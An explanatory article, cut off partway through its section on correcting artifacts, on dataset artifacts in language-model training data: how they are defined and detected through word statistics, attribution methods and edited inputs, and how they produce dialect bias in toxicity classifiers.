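# Dataset Artifacts, Fairness in Pretrained Language Models, and the Case for Deploying Models Not Fully Understood

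## What a dataset artifact is and how it leads to unfair predictions

A language model learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to produce new text or sort existing text into categories. People use such models to answer questions, summarise documents and decide which social media posts to take down. Some of the patterns a model learns, called dataset artifacts, are accidents of how people put its training data together. Many artifacts only make a model look more capable in tests than it is. Some lead it to treat groups of people unfairly, for instance by flagging harmless posts as abusive more often when Black Americans write them. Researchers disagree about whether finding and correcting artifacts can make models fair, and about what to do with a model in the meantime, since no method catches every fault.

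### Training, features and labels

Most current language models are trained in two stages. Pretraining adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it better predicts a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a much smaller dataset chosen for a particular task or behaviour. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, for example, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) used 21,606 examples to fine-tune the OLMo-2 family of models, which had already been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

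A fine-tuning dataset for classification pairs each input with a label, the answer that the model should learn to give. The label might be "offensive" for a tweet or "positive" for a film review. Paid workers usually supply the labels. A feature is any property of the input, such as the presence of a certain word, the length of a sentence or the writer's dialect. Training strengthens the model's reliance on whatever features help predict the labels, whether they bear on the answer or merely tend to occur with it.

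### The definition

In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) define a dataset artifact as a feature f that correlates with the label y in the distribution D but not in the distribution D*. Here f(x) equals 1 if an input x has the feature and 0 if it does not. D is the distribution that the training examples come from, and D* is the target distribution, the ideal population of correctly labelled cases that the dataset should represent.

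Nobody can collect D*, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest imagining a stand-in in which well-trained annotators with all the relevant expertise label a careful random sample of the cases the model will be used on. That is a demanding standard, and when labels are a matter of judgment, people disagree about what D* should contain. The definition also covers only the data. A dataset can contain an artifact that a given model never learns, so showing that the artifact does harm requires showing that the model uses the correlation as well as that the correlation exists.

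The artifacts in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) are among the best documented. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and a label that records whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) reports that 2,368 of the training items containing the word "nobody" are labeled "contradiction" and 13 are not. A model that predicts "contradiction" whenever an item contains "nobody" will be right on 99.5% of these items without comparing the two sentences. But the word alone does not determine the label. "The hall is empty" entails "Nobody is in the hall", and the model would wrongly label that pair a contradiction.

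The skew comes from the way people wrote the items. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes how crowd workers saw a premise, typically a photo caption, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. A quick way to write a contradiction is to negate something. Given a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". To measure how well such habits predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained and tested a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It labeled 67% of the test items correctly, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 34%. The dataset can mislead even if every label is correct, because the skew is in which items people thought to write.

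Gathering more data in the same way does not help, and the reason takes only a line of algebra. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, model a worker's habits as a kind of selective rejection. Suppose a task has two labels, 0 and 1, and in unbiased data some word goes with each of them half the time. A worker who thinks of an example with that word and label 0 discards it with probability r and starts again. Among the examples with the word that survive, the share with label 1 is then

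0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

The share is one half when r = 0, which is the correct value, and 91% when r = 0.9. The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more data only brings the measured share closer to the wrong value. Gardner and colleagues offer this as a fair approximation of the resulting data, not as a theory of how workers think.

### Single words and larger patterns

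Pezeshkpour and colleagues call "nobody" a granular artifact because the feature is one discrete unit of the input, here a word. An abstract artifact is a pattern that no individual word carries. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied one such pattern, word overlap, in MultiNLI, a later inference dataset that draws on several genres of text. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. "The actor was paid by the judge" also contains every word of that hypothesis but does not entail it. A model could get the first pair right by predicting entailment whenever the words overlap. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training items that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. Even those 261 are weak evidence against the rule, since 133 of them have a negation in the premise only,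 and a model can account for them with a separate rule about negation.

They then fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, on this data. BERT did well on the dataset's own test items, but its accuracy was 0% on new pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Counting words would not have exposed the problem, because the words in such pairs are ordinary and only their arrangement matters.

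Newer and larger models than BERT are also susceptible. Shaib and colleagues built a fine-tuning dataset in which each subject area, such as a person's occupation or a place's country, had its own grammatical sentence pattern. A 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on it completed facts with an accuracy of 0.94 in the familiar pattern and 0.40 in a pattern borrowed from another area. When the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, which changed the meaning but kept the grammar, accuracy was still 0.93. Because they had planted the correlation themselves, the result shows that a model will learn such a shortcut, but not how often real data contains one. They also found signs of the same reliance in GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, which they had not trained, on part of an existing instruction dataset.

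### From labels to false alarms

The same mechanism leads to unfair predictions when the feature is associated with a group of people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) traced this from the training data to the errors of toxicity classifiers, which judge whether a post is hateful or offensive.

One of their datasets was a collection of 24,783 tweets that Davidson, Warmsley, Macy and Weber had published in 2017. Those researchers found the tweets by searching for 1,000 terms from HateBase, an online database of hate speech vocabulary. Such a search returns tweets from people who use a word as an insult, but also from people who use it among themselves, as many Black Americans do with a form of the n-word. At least three crowd workers then labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither, and 77% of the tweets received the label "offensive".

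Sap and colleagues next estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans but not unique to them. They used an existing model of word use, built from census data and 60 million tweets with known locations. The probability of AAE correlated with the label "offensive" at r = 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In a second dataset of about 100,000 tweets, it correlated with the label "abusive" at 0.35.

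A correlation in D is not necessarily an artifact. The AAE tweets in these collections may really have been more offensive, in which case careful experts would have labelled them the same way. Sap and colleagues tested part of this by asking new workers to rate 1,351 of the tweets. When workers saw only the text, they judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. The figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1% when they pointed out the author's likely race. So people who know more about a tweet label it differently. Since Pezeshkpour and colleagues propose to approximate D* through well-informed labelling, this difference is good evidence that part of the correlation is an artifact, though it does not show how large a part. Three quarters of the workers were White, and Sap and colleagues note that a wish not to seem prejudiced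 may have influenced the answers.

A classifier trained on the original labels reproduced the pattern. It flagged as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that the workers had not considered offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in what Sap and colleagues call White-aligned English. If anything, the gap understates the problem, because the measurement treats the workers' labels as correct. If a worker wrongly marked a harmless AAE tweet as offensive and the classifier flagged it too, that counts as a success.

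The classifier's overall accuracy was higher on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on White-aligned ones (87.5%), so anyone who compared only accuracy would have concluded that it served AAE speakers better. Accuracy was probably higher on AAE tweets because so many of them are labeled "offensive" in the dataset that flagging nearly all of them usually matches the label. False alarms matter far more in ordinary use, where most posts are harmless. When Sap and colleagues ran the classifier on a large general sample of tweets, it gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, against 18.5% for White-aligned ones. On tweets from people who had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for White authors. In both comparisons, Sap and colleagues explicitly assume that neither group's tweets are more toxic on average.

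They saw the effect in a commercial tool as well. Perspective, a scoring service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, rated "I saw him yesterday" as 6% toxic and an equivalent AAE sentence, "I saw his ass yesterday", as 95% toxic. (Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service.)

Sap and colleagues trained small networks, not pretrained language models, but much of their finding carries over. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same disparity in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets, so a quirk of one dataset is unlikely to be the cause. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested a version of BERT that its developers had fine-tuned to detect toxic comments. Across 10,000 tweets in each dialect, the model's average toxicity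 score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for standard American English. Ghimire tested only this model and had no human labels to check whether the tweets were harmless. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services and found that they often relied on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech and flagged too many reclaimed slurs, which are slurs that the targeted group has taken over for its own use.

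Platforms increasingly use large language models to moderate posts according to a written policy. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight such systems on 300 posts containing slurs, which members of the affected communities had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement with the community labels, on a scale where 0 is chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 and was lowest for the n-word. None of the eight is among the newest models. The disparity seen in the 2019 classifiers persists in these systems, but Chance and Chang could not establish its cause, and an artifact in the training data is only one possible cause.

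### When an artifact is unfair

Many artifacts have nothing to do with fairness. Film reviews on IMDB sometimes include a score, such as "8/10", and a model can predict the sentiment from that number instead of from the reviewer's prose. Pezeshkpour and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on such reviews, then changed the scores in 100 test reviews to the opposite extreme, 1 for a positive review and 10 for a negative one. The prediction flipped in 38% of cases. This defect would mislead anyone who relied on the model, but its errors don't affect one group of people more than another. The same is true of the word "nobody" in SNLI.

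The toxicity case is different because the feature is tied to a particular group of people. Unfair bias here means a difference in how a model treats or depicts groups of people that cannot be justified. Finding it requires comparing the rate of each kind of error between groups, not just knowing that the model relies on an artifact. The AAE disparity, for example, doesn't show up in the accuracy figures but is clear in the false positive rates.

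Sometimes the feature behind an artifact is a word that names a group. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, describes a toxicity dataset in which words for queer identities appeared disproportionately often in comments labeled "toxic". Dialect is harder to spot. According to Sap and colleagues, earlier work on bias in hate speech data had looked only for explicit mentions of identity. Removing every such word from the data would have left the artifact involving African American English (AAE) in place.

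### Fairer models, and whether to deploy them

Pezeshkpour and colleagues end their 2021 paper with a statement on its wider impact. They write that biases in large pretrained models often, "though not always", reflect artifacts in the training data. Better tools for finding artifacts, such as the attribution methods they developed to trace a prediction back to words and training examples, might therefore eventually let people deploy "more robust and fairer models". But they expect no method to be foolproof, and they add that one may still ask whether the benefits of deploying a model "whose behavior we do not fully understand" are worth the harm it may do.

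They leave that question unanswered, and better detection would not answer it. A developer who had removed every known artifact would still have to decide what to do about the unknown ones. If finding and removing artifacts, the main tool for reducing harm, turns out to miss most of the unfairness in models, that decision gets harder.

To make models fairer, some researchers want to repair the data, where the false correlation came from. Others want to change the training so that a model relies less on shortcuts, whatever the data contains. Critics of both approaches argue that artifacts are not the only problem, since a correlation can accurately describe an unequal society and still lead a model to treat people unjustly. Some people would deploy a model once it does well enough on tests, whether or not anyone can explain how it works. Others think developers should hold back a model they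 do not understand, at least where its mistakes could seriously harm people. A middle position is to deploy the model with restricted uses, continued monitoring and a way to withdraw it when it fails.

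## Finding artifacts: word statistics, attribution and edited inputs

An artifact does harm only if a model relies on it, so a search for harmful artifacts has to examine both the data and the model. Counting words reveals correlations in a dataset without using a model. Attribution methods score words or training examples by how much they contributed to a model's prediction. To test a suspected feature, researchers can edit it out of an input and check whether the prediction changes.

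### Counting words

A word that has nothing to do with the label should appear with each label about as often as chance predicts. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the departure from chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The numerator is the share of examples that have both the word and the label. The denominator is the share that would have both if the two were unrelated. PMI is therefore 0 when they are unrelated and positive when they occur together more often than that.

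When Gururangan and colleagues ranked the words of SNLI by their PMI with each label, generic words such as "outdoors" and "animal" came near the top for entailment, modifiers such as "tall" and "sad" for neutral, and "nobody" and "sleeping" for contradiction. Saying that someone is sleeping contradicts a photo caption that describes them doing something else. Some of the top words may come from the instructions, which gave workers "There are animals outdoors" as an entailed hypothesis for a caption about two dogs running through a field.

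Language models pick up cues from their instructions too. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) examines inference datasets that models wrote in place of crowd workers. Two of the words that predicted the neutral label in Llama's data, "Someone" and "catch", appear in the prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times.

PMI can rank rare words too high. Dividing p(word, label) by p(word) gives the share of the word's examples that carry the label, so when the labels are equally common, PMI ranks words by that share alone. A word that occurs once has a share of 100% and outranks "nobody" at 99.5%. Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by adding 100, an arbitrary number, to the raw counts. If each label gets 100 extra examples, the share for the one-off word drops to 101/301, or 34%, while the share for "nobody"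 drops only to 92%.

Gardner and colleagues replaced the ranking with a significance test that takes frequency into account:

z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p0 is the share to expect if the word carries no information. SNLI has three labels, so p0 = 1/3. The denominator is the typical distance between p̂ and p0 that chance alone would produce. For "nobody", using the counts from Serrano and colleagues, n = 2,381 and p̂ = 0.9945, so

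z = (0.9945 − 0.3333) / √(0.3333 × 0.6667 / 2,381) = 0.6612 / 0.00966 ≈ 68.

A word that occurs once, with the label "contradiction", has a z of only 1.4. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words, some of which would deviate from 1/3 by chance, so they divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000. A word then needs a z of about 5 to be significant. A very common word can reach that with a slight skew. If a word occurs 100,000 times and 36% of those occurrences are labeled neutral, its z is about 18.

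The test therefore finds many artifacts that would rank low by PMI. "For" and "to" have the two highest scores for the neutral label, which fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose to the premise ("to catch a stick"). "There" has the highest score for entailment.

Researchers can count more than single words. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) scores pairs of neighbouring words and finds that "nobody is" occurs only in contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues also counted sentence length and found that half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral. In each case the researchers had to choose what to count, and no list of words covers an abstract artifact such as word overlap.

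### When a correlation is not an artifact

The choice of p0 is an assumption about the target distribution D*. Gardner and colleagues argue that in any task that requires understanding language, no single word should predict the label, so every such correlation is spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats two different kinds of correlation as one. Suppose that reviewers happen to like pizza, so that "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" does not change the sentiment, while changing it to "the pizza was greasy" reverses it. A model should therefore ignore the correlation with "pizza" but can reasonably use the one with "amazing", and the z-score does not distinguish between them.

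Eisenstein also shows that a word can matter without correlating with the label. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones used negation ("was not disappointing", "was not delicious"), "delicious" would appear equally often with each label. Its z-score would be near 0, yet replacing it with "disappointing" would still reverse the meaning of any sentence. Such a balance is very unlikely in real text, so nearly every word will correlate with some label. For a given skew, z grows with the square root of n, so most words will exceed the threshold in a large enough dataset.

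This objection barely weakens the SNLI results, because the word "nobody" plainly should not reveal whether one sentence follows from another. The objection is much stronger for sentiment, because careful annotators labelling a random sample of real film reviews would also find "amazing" mostly in the positive ones. The word is therefore not an artifact under the definition that compares D with D*. Eisenstein concludes that identifying spurious correlations takes knowledge of the task. The same must hold for toxicity, where someone has to judge whether a word should count as evidence of abuse.

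### From a correlation to a model's behaviour

Word counts can show that a shortcut exists, but they don't show whether a model uses it. Gururangan and colleagues got some evidence on this by splitting the SNLI test items into those their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly and those it got wrong, then testing three leading models of the time on each part. The best model scored 93.4% on the first part and 72.7% on the second. This suggests heavy reliance on artifacts, though the items the classifier got wrong may also be harder for other reasons.

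The technique is still in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and finds it most confident about contradictions, with "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main cues.

Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores to the 50 with the lowest. The high-scoring words raised the model's probability for their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. But one-word inputs are very unlike the sentences in the dataset, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that the model may treat the same words differently in context.

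Serrano and colleagues tested models on ordinary sentences containing a suspect word, separating those with the word's usual label from the rest. A model that does not use the correlation should be equally accurate on both groups. They pooled the 50 words most strongly tied to each label and calculated the probability that randomly reshuffling the model's correct answers would favour the usual labels as much as the real results did. For RoBERTa, another BERT relative, this probability was at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ on SNLI. On QNLI, a dataset with weaker correlations, it was 0.0057, 0.024 and 0.053 in three training runs. Models clearly learn these correlations when they are strong, but how much a model learns from weak ones can vary between training runs.

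### Scoring the words in an input

Feature attribution explains one prediction at a time by scoring each word of the input. A common version uses gradients. A language model converts each word t into a list of numbers, its embedding e(t). The loss L is a number that gets smaller as the model becomes more confident in the answer it gave, and the gradient of L with respect to e(t) records how L would change if each number in the embedding changed slightly. The score is

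score(t) = −∇L · e(t),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Because of the minus sign, words that support the prediction get positive scores. A variant called integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input. Researchers usually show the scores as a heatmap over the text, called a saliency map.

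Saliency maps are more useful for tasks like sentiment analysis, where individual words largely determine the answer, than for tasks where the answer depends on how words relate. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, give the example of a model that correctly judges that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". Every content word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so highlighting words would not show whether the model understood the passive or only noticed the overlap.

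A saliency map also cannot highlight something missing from the input. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained an image classifier to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the sheep pictures. The model then often mistook sheep without a square for cows. A saliency map of one such mistake highlighted the sheep, because there was no square to highlight.

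### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Instance attribution looks for the source of a prediction in the training data. The most exact way to measure the effect of one training example would be to remove it and train the model again, which is far too expensive to repeat for thousands of examples. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate the effect without retraining. In the form that Han and colleagues use, the score of training example i for a given prediction is

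influence(i) = ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i).

All gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The rightmost term, ∇L(i), describes how training on example i would shift the parameters. H, the Hessian, is a matrix measuring how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the shift in directions where the rest of the data tightly constrains the parameters and enlarges it where the constraint is weak. ∇L(test) then converts the resulting shift into a change in the model's confidence in the prediction. A positive score means that the example supports the prediction, so removing it should lower that confidence.

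The estimate can be close, as in a model whose only parameter is the average of ten numbers. If the average is 5 and one of the numbers is 14, the influence function with squared-error loss estimates that removing the 14 lowers the average by (14 − 5)/10 = 0.9. The true drop is 1.0, since the other nine numbers average 4.

Influence functions are guaranteed to be accurate only if the loss surface has a single bowl-shaped minimum and training has reached it. Neither is true of BERT, so Han and colleagues tested whether they work for it anyway. They fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 inference examples, removed the 10% with the highest influence on a prediction, and trained it again. The model's confidence in that prediction fell by 11.6% on average, while removing a random 10% changed it by 0.1%. For sentiment, the drops were 6.0% and 1.7%. They tested only 30 inference examples and 50 sentiment examples,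 but the difference is large enough to suggest that influence scores are informative.

The most influential training examples for the test pair about the manager and the secretary shared its high overlap between premise and hypothesis, though they were unrelated in topic. One of them paired "Because you're having fun" with an identical sentence.

Han and colleagues measured this by fitting a curve to overlap as a function of influence. The curve bends upwards if overlap is high among the examples that most strongly support or oppose a prediction. On HANS, the test set that McCoy and colleagues built to expose the overlap shortcut, the coefficient for the bend was about 0.0033. It was nearly the same whether or not the model answered "entailment", so overlapping examples shaped even the predictions that avoided the error. On ordinary inference examples the coefficient was 0.00065, which suggests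 that a test set built around an artifact can exaggerate how much a model relies on that artifact in normal use.

Han and colleagues also examined whether saliency and influence agree. In sentiment analysis, training examples that contained the test input's most salient word tended to have more influence on the prediction. In natural language inference, such examples tended to have less. At least one of the two methods must therefore be a poor guide to how the model handles inference, and Han and colleagues think saliency is the weaker one there. They caution that finding an artifact in the most influential examples is necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that the model used it.

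Influence functions are hard to use because they require so much computation. Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes on a graphics card to score 10,000 training examples for a single test input. Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) estimated in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* that storing the full Hessian for BERT would take about 12 petabytes, so in practice researchers approximate it. They also compared influence functions with a much simpler method, which picks the training examples whose internal representations in the model are closest to that of the test input.

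In their sentiment experiment, removing the 500 closest examples and retraining lowered the probability of the original prediction by 0.54, compared with 0.53 for the 500 most influential examples and 0.02 for 500 random ones. Influence functions did better on inference (0.41 against 0.27) but were poor at exposing the overlap artifact. On test pairs where the model had wrongly predicted entailment, the average overlap was 0.43 in the most influential training example, barely above the 0.40 in a random example, and 0.56 in the closest one. This was mainly because a few training examples with high loss dominated the influence rankings, whatever the test input. A normalised version of the score, which compares the directions of the gradients but not their sizes, raised the average overlap in the most influential example to 0.55.

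Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score groups of training examples by how much more uncertain a prediction becomes without them. This gives credit to examples that reduce uncertainty rather than to those that stand out because of a noisy label.

### Highlighting words inside training examples

A list of influential training examples doesn't show what the examples have in common. Pezeshkpour and colleagues proposed combining both kinds of attribution in a method called training-feature attribution, which finds the training examples that influenced a prediction and then scores the words in them. One version takes the gradient of the influence score with respect to each word of a training example, which shows how much that word contributed to the example's influence. If a toxicity classifier flags "yo! that's sick", for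 example, the method might highlight the exclamation mark in the training example "shut up!".

They recommend a procedure with four steps:

1. Build a validation set, preferably of difficult cases that are likely to expose the model's faults.
2. Apply feature, instance and training-feature attribution to the model's predictions on that set.
3. Look for patterns. To find granular artifacts, count which words keep getting high scores. To find abstract ones, read the heatmaps of influential training examples.
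4. Test each suspected artifact by editing validation examples and watching the predictions.

They first tried to recover two known artifacts. One was the film ratings on IMDB. They chose 100 test reviews that contained a rating and counted how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among the five top-scoring words. Integrated gradients alone succeeded in 78% of cases and plain gradients in 64%. Normalised influence alone, which treats every word of an influential review as equally important, never did. The other artifact was word overlap on HANS. Here they counted how often the top-scoring word of an influential training example appeared in both its premise and its hypothesis, which would happen 16.7% of the time with random words. The results for training-feature attribution depended on how they combined the parts:

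| How the method picks training examples | How it scores their words | Film ratings found | Word overlap found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Gradients | 84.0% | 71.6% |
| Similarity | Integrated gradients | 53.0% | 80.9% |
| Similarity | Word classifier | 99.0% | – |
| Normalised influence | Gradients | 98.0% | 37.9% |
| Normalised influence | Integrated gradients | 78.0% | 39.5% |
| Normalised influence | Word classifier | 48.0% | – |

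(The word classifier learns to tell the most influential training examples from the least influential ones by their words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did not apply it to word overlap.)

The best result, 99%, beats any method that scores only the input. But the worst variant did much worse than integrated gradients alone, and only one variant passed 70% on both artifacts. Pezeshkpour and colleagues could tell which variant worked because they knew which artifacts it was supposed to find. Someone looking for an unknown artifact would not have that advantage.

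They then looked for new artifacts, starting with the tweets in which Sap and colleagues had found the dialect problem. They fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 of them and studied its mistakes. They learned nothing from reading the influential training tweets in full. After they set aside words from a hate-speech lexicon, training-feature attribution returned "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". To check these, they replaced each one with a blank in the tweets that contained it. Masking "white" changed the prediction in 33.3% of cases, "you" in 13.6%, "!" in 7.6% and "trash" in 5.0%. Masking a random word changed it in 1.8%.

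The last case was BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. When the model wrongly answered a question of the form "Is X the same as Y?", the most influential training examples tended to have the same form. Pezeshkpour and colleagues reworded every such question as "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer. Only 23% of the predictions changed. The form of the question did not correlate with either answer in the training data, so it is not an artifact by their definition, but the experiment still uncovered a serious fault.

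Finally, they tested whether people could use the methods. They planted artifacts in IMDB reviews, such as an adjective ("cinematic") that appeared only in positive training reviews, and asked nine graduate students to find them from ten misclassified reviews at a time. The students identified 47.0% of the artifacts with training-feature attribution, 31.6% with integrated gradients and 3.7% with influential examples alone, where most of them soon gave up. This ranking is plausible, but each student used each method only once. Even with the best method, the students missed more than half of the artifacts, although they knew there was one to find and the artifacts almost determined the label.

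These experiments are now dated. Han and colleagues published theirs in 2020, and the final version of Pezeshkpour and colleagues' training-feature paper came out in 2022. Both used BERT classifiers fine-tuned on at most 10,000 examples to choose between a few labels. Their findings show how the methods work and where they can fail, but give little evidence of how well the methods would work on a current model that writes free text. Bacha and George have since applied the idea to images. In their experiment with sheep and cows, the method traced the mistake to the red square in the training pictures, which the ordinary saliency map had missed.

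### Editing the input

Attribution scores can point to a possible artifact, and editing the input tests whether the model relies on it, but the result depends on the edit. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues deleted the ratings from the IMDB reviews, only 9% of the predictions changed. When they replaced each rating with 10 minus its value, 34% changed, not much less than the 38% that changed when they substituted the opposite extreme. Only the deletion is a counterfactual edit in the strict sense, since it removes the feature and adds nothing, while the other two add evidence for the wrong answer. The deletion therefore measures how often a prediction depends on the rating being present, and the reversals measure how often a rating can override the rest of the review.

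An edit is also hard to interpret if it may have changed the correct label. "White" and "trash" both appeared on the list for the tweets, and together they form an insult. Blanking out "white" in a tweet that contains the phrase may remove part of what made it offensive, so even a good model might change its answer. The 33.3% shows that the model relies on the word, but showing that the word is an artifact would also require checking that the edited tweets still deserve their original labels.

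Sometimes researchers choose an example where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In SNLI, hypotheses that add a detail are often neutral, so a model may learn to answer "neutral" whenever the hypothesis contains new information. *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* (2023) tests this with a premise about a man wearing only red pants and the hypothesis that he is wearing a black shirt. The word "only" makes this a contradiction, but the model predicts "neutral".

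### Artifacts that nobody suspects

Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the first step, building a validation set that exposes the fault, the biggest challenge. Their IMDB test used reviews they had chosen because they contained ratings, and their overlap test used a dataset that McCoy and colleagues had designed to reveal overlap. Their method also inherits the weaknesses of its parts. Bacha and George point to earlier work in which some saliency maps hardly changed when researchers replaced a trained model's parameters with random ones, so those maps could not have reflected what the model had learned.

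Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanation methods help a user who does not know which artifact to look for. They trained image classifiers on data with a planted artifact, such as a hospital tag on the X-rays of young children, and compared them with models that did not rely on it. On images with the tag, saliency maps could usually identify it as the cause of a prediction, but they also tended to highlight it for models that did not use it. On images without the tag, the maps did not reliably reveal a problem with the model. When the planted artifact was a blurred background, it was hard to detect with any of the methods.

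They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a classifier for deployment. Among people not warned about artifacts, the median rating for a defective model was 4 without an explanation. It was 3 with saliency maps, influential examples or a measure of the model's reliance on concepts the user names in advance, so the explanations did not lead people to reject the model. Among people who were warned, only those given the concept measure rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

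*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some explanation methods may be effective against unknown artifacts, and proposes a common score for comparing them. Adebayo and colleagues studied only images, and they note that a similar experiment on text, by Bastings and colleagues, found that success depends on the task and the artifact. Some methods may therefore work well in particular cases, but a developer whose search finds no artifacts still cannot be sure there are none.

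The dialect artifact shows why this matters for fairness. Sap and colleagues found it because they suspected that dialect played a role and could estimate the dialect of each tweet. Pezeshkpour and colleagues applied three kinds of attribution to the same dataset and got lists of punctuation marks and common words. An auditor with only those lists would have had no particular reason to compare error rates on tweets in African American English with error rates on other tweets.

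## Correcting artifacts: the evidence that it makes models fairer

People who favour correcting artifacts, whether in the data or in the training, consider it the most direct way to make models fairer. If a toxicity classifier flags harmless comments because they mention Muslims, the fault comes from a correlation in its training data, and a developer can fix it without understanding everything else the model does. Anyone can check the result by comparing each group's error rates before and after the correction. The gains can be large. In one set of experiments from 2026, accuracy for the worst-served group rose by 13 percentage points for one model and 16 for another, without anyone labelling comments by identity.

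### Measuring accuracy for the worst-served group

Much of the evidence comes from CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. Annotators marked each comment as toxic or not and recorded whether it mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and White. Pairing each identity with each label gives 16 overlapping groups, such as non-toxic comments that mention Muslims. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned BERT on this dataset in the ordinary way. The model classified 92.1% of comments correctly on average but only 55.6% in the worst group. The same 16 groups are still a standard test, used for instance in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under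 Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026).

Every error in the eight harmless groups is a false alarm and every error in the eight toxic groups is missed abuse, so readers can't tell from a worst-group figure alone which kind of error it measures. The groups are also defined by whom a comment mentions, not by who wrote it, so the measure would not detect a disparity like the one Sap and colleagues found for African American English.

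### Changing the data

The simplest way to weaken a correlation is to add examples that break it. An editor changes an existing example just enough to make a different label correct. Counterfactual edits used to test models do the opposite, removing a feature while keeping the label. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) reports that a model trained on 8,300 SNLI items, most of them edited versions of the rest, was right on 67.1% of edited test pairs. A model trained on 8,300 unedited items was right on 55.4%, and one trained on 500,000 unedited items was right on 64.3%. On ordinary test items, however, the model trained on 500,000 items was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the model trained on edited items.

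The benefit depends on what the workers change. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that a label may legitimately depend on several features, but workers looking for a quick edit change only a few of them. If they usually flip the label by inserting "not", the new examples teach the model about "not" but little about the other ways sentences can conflict.

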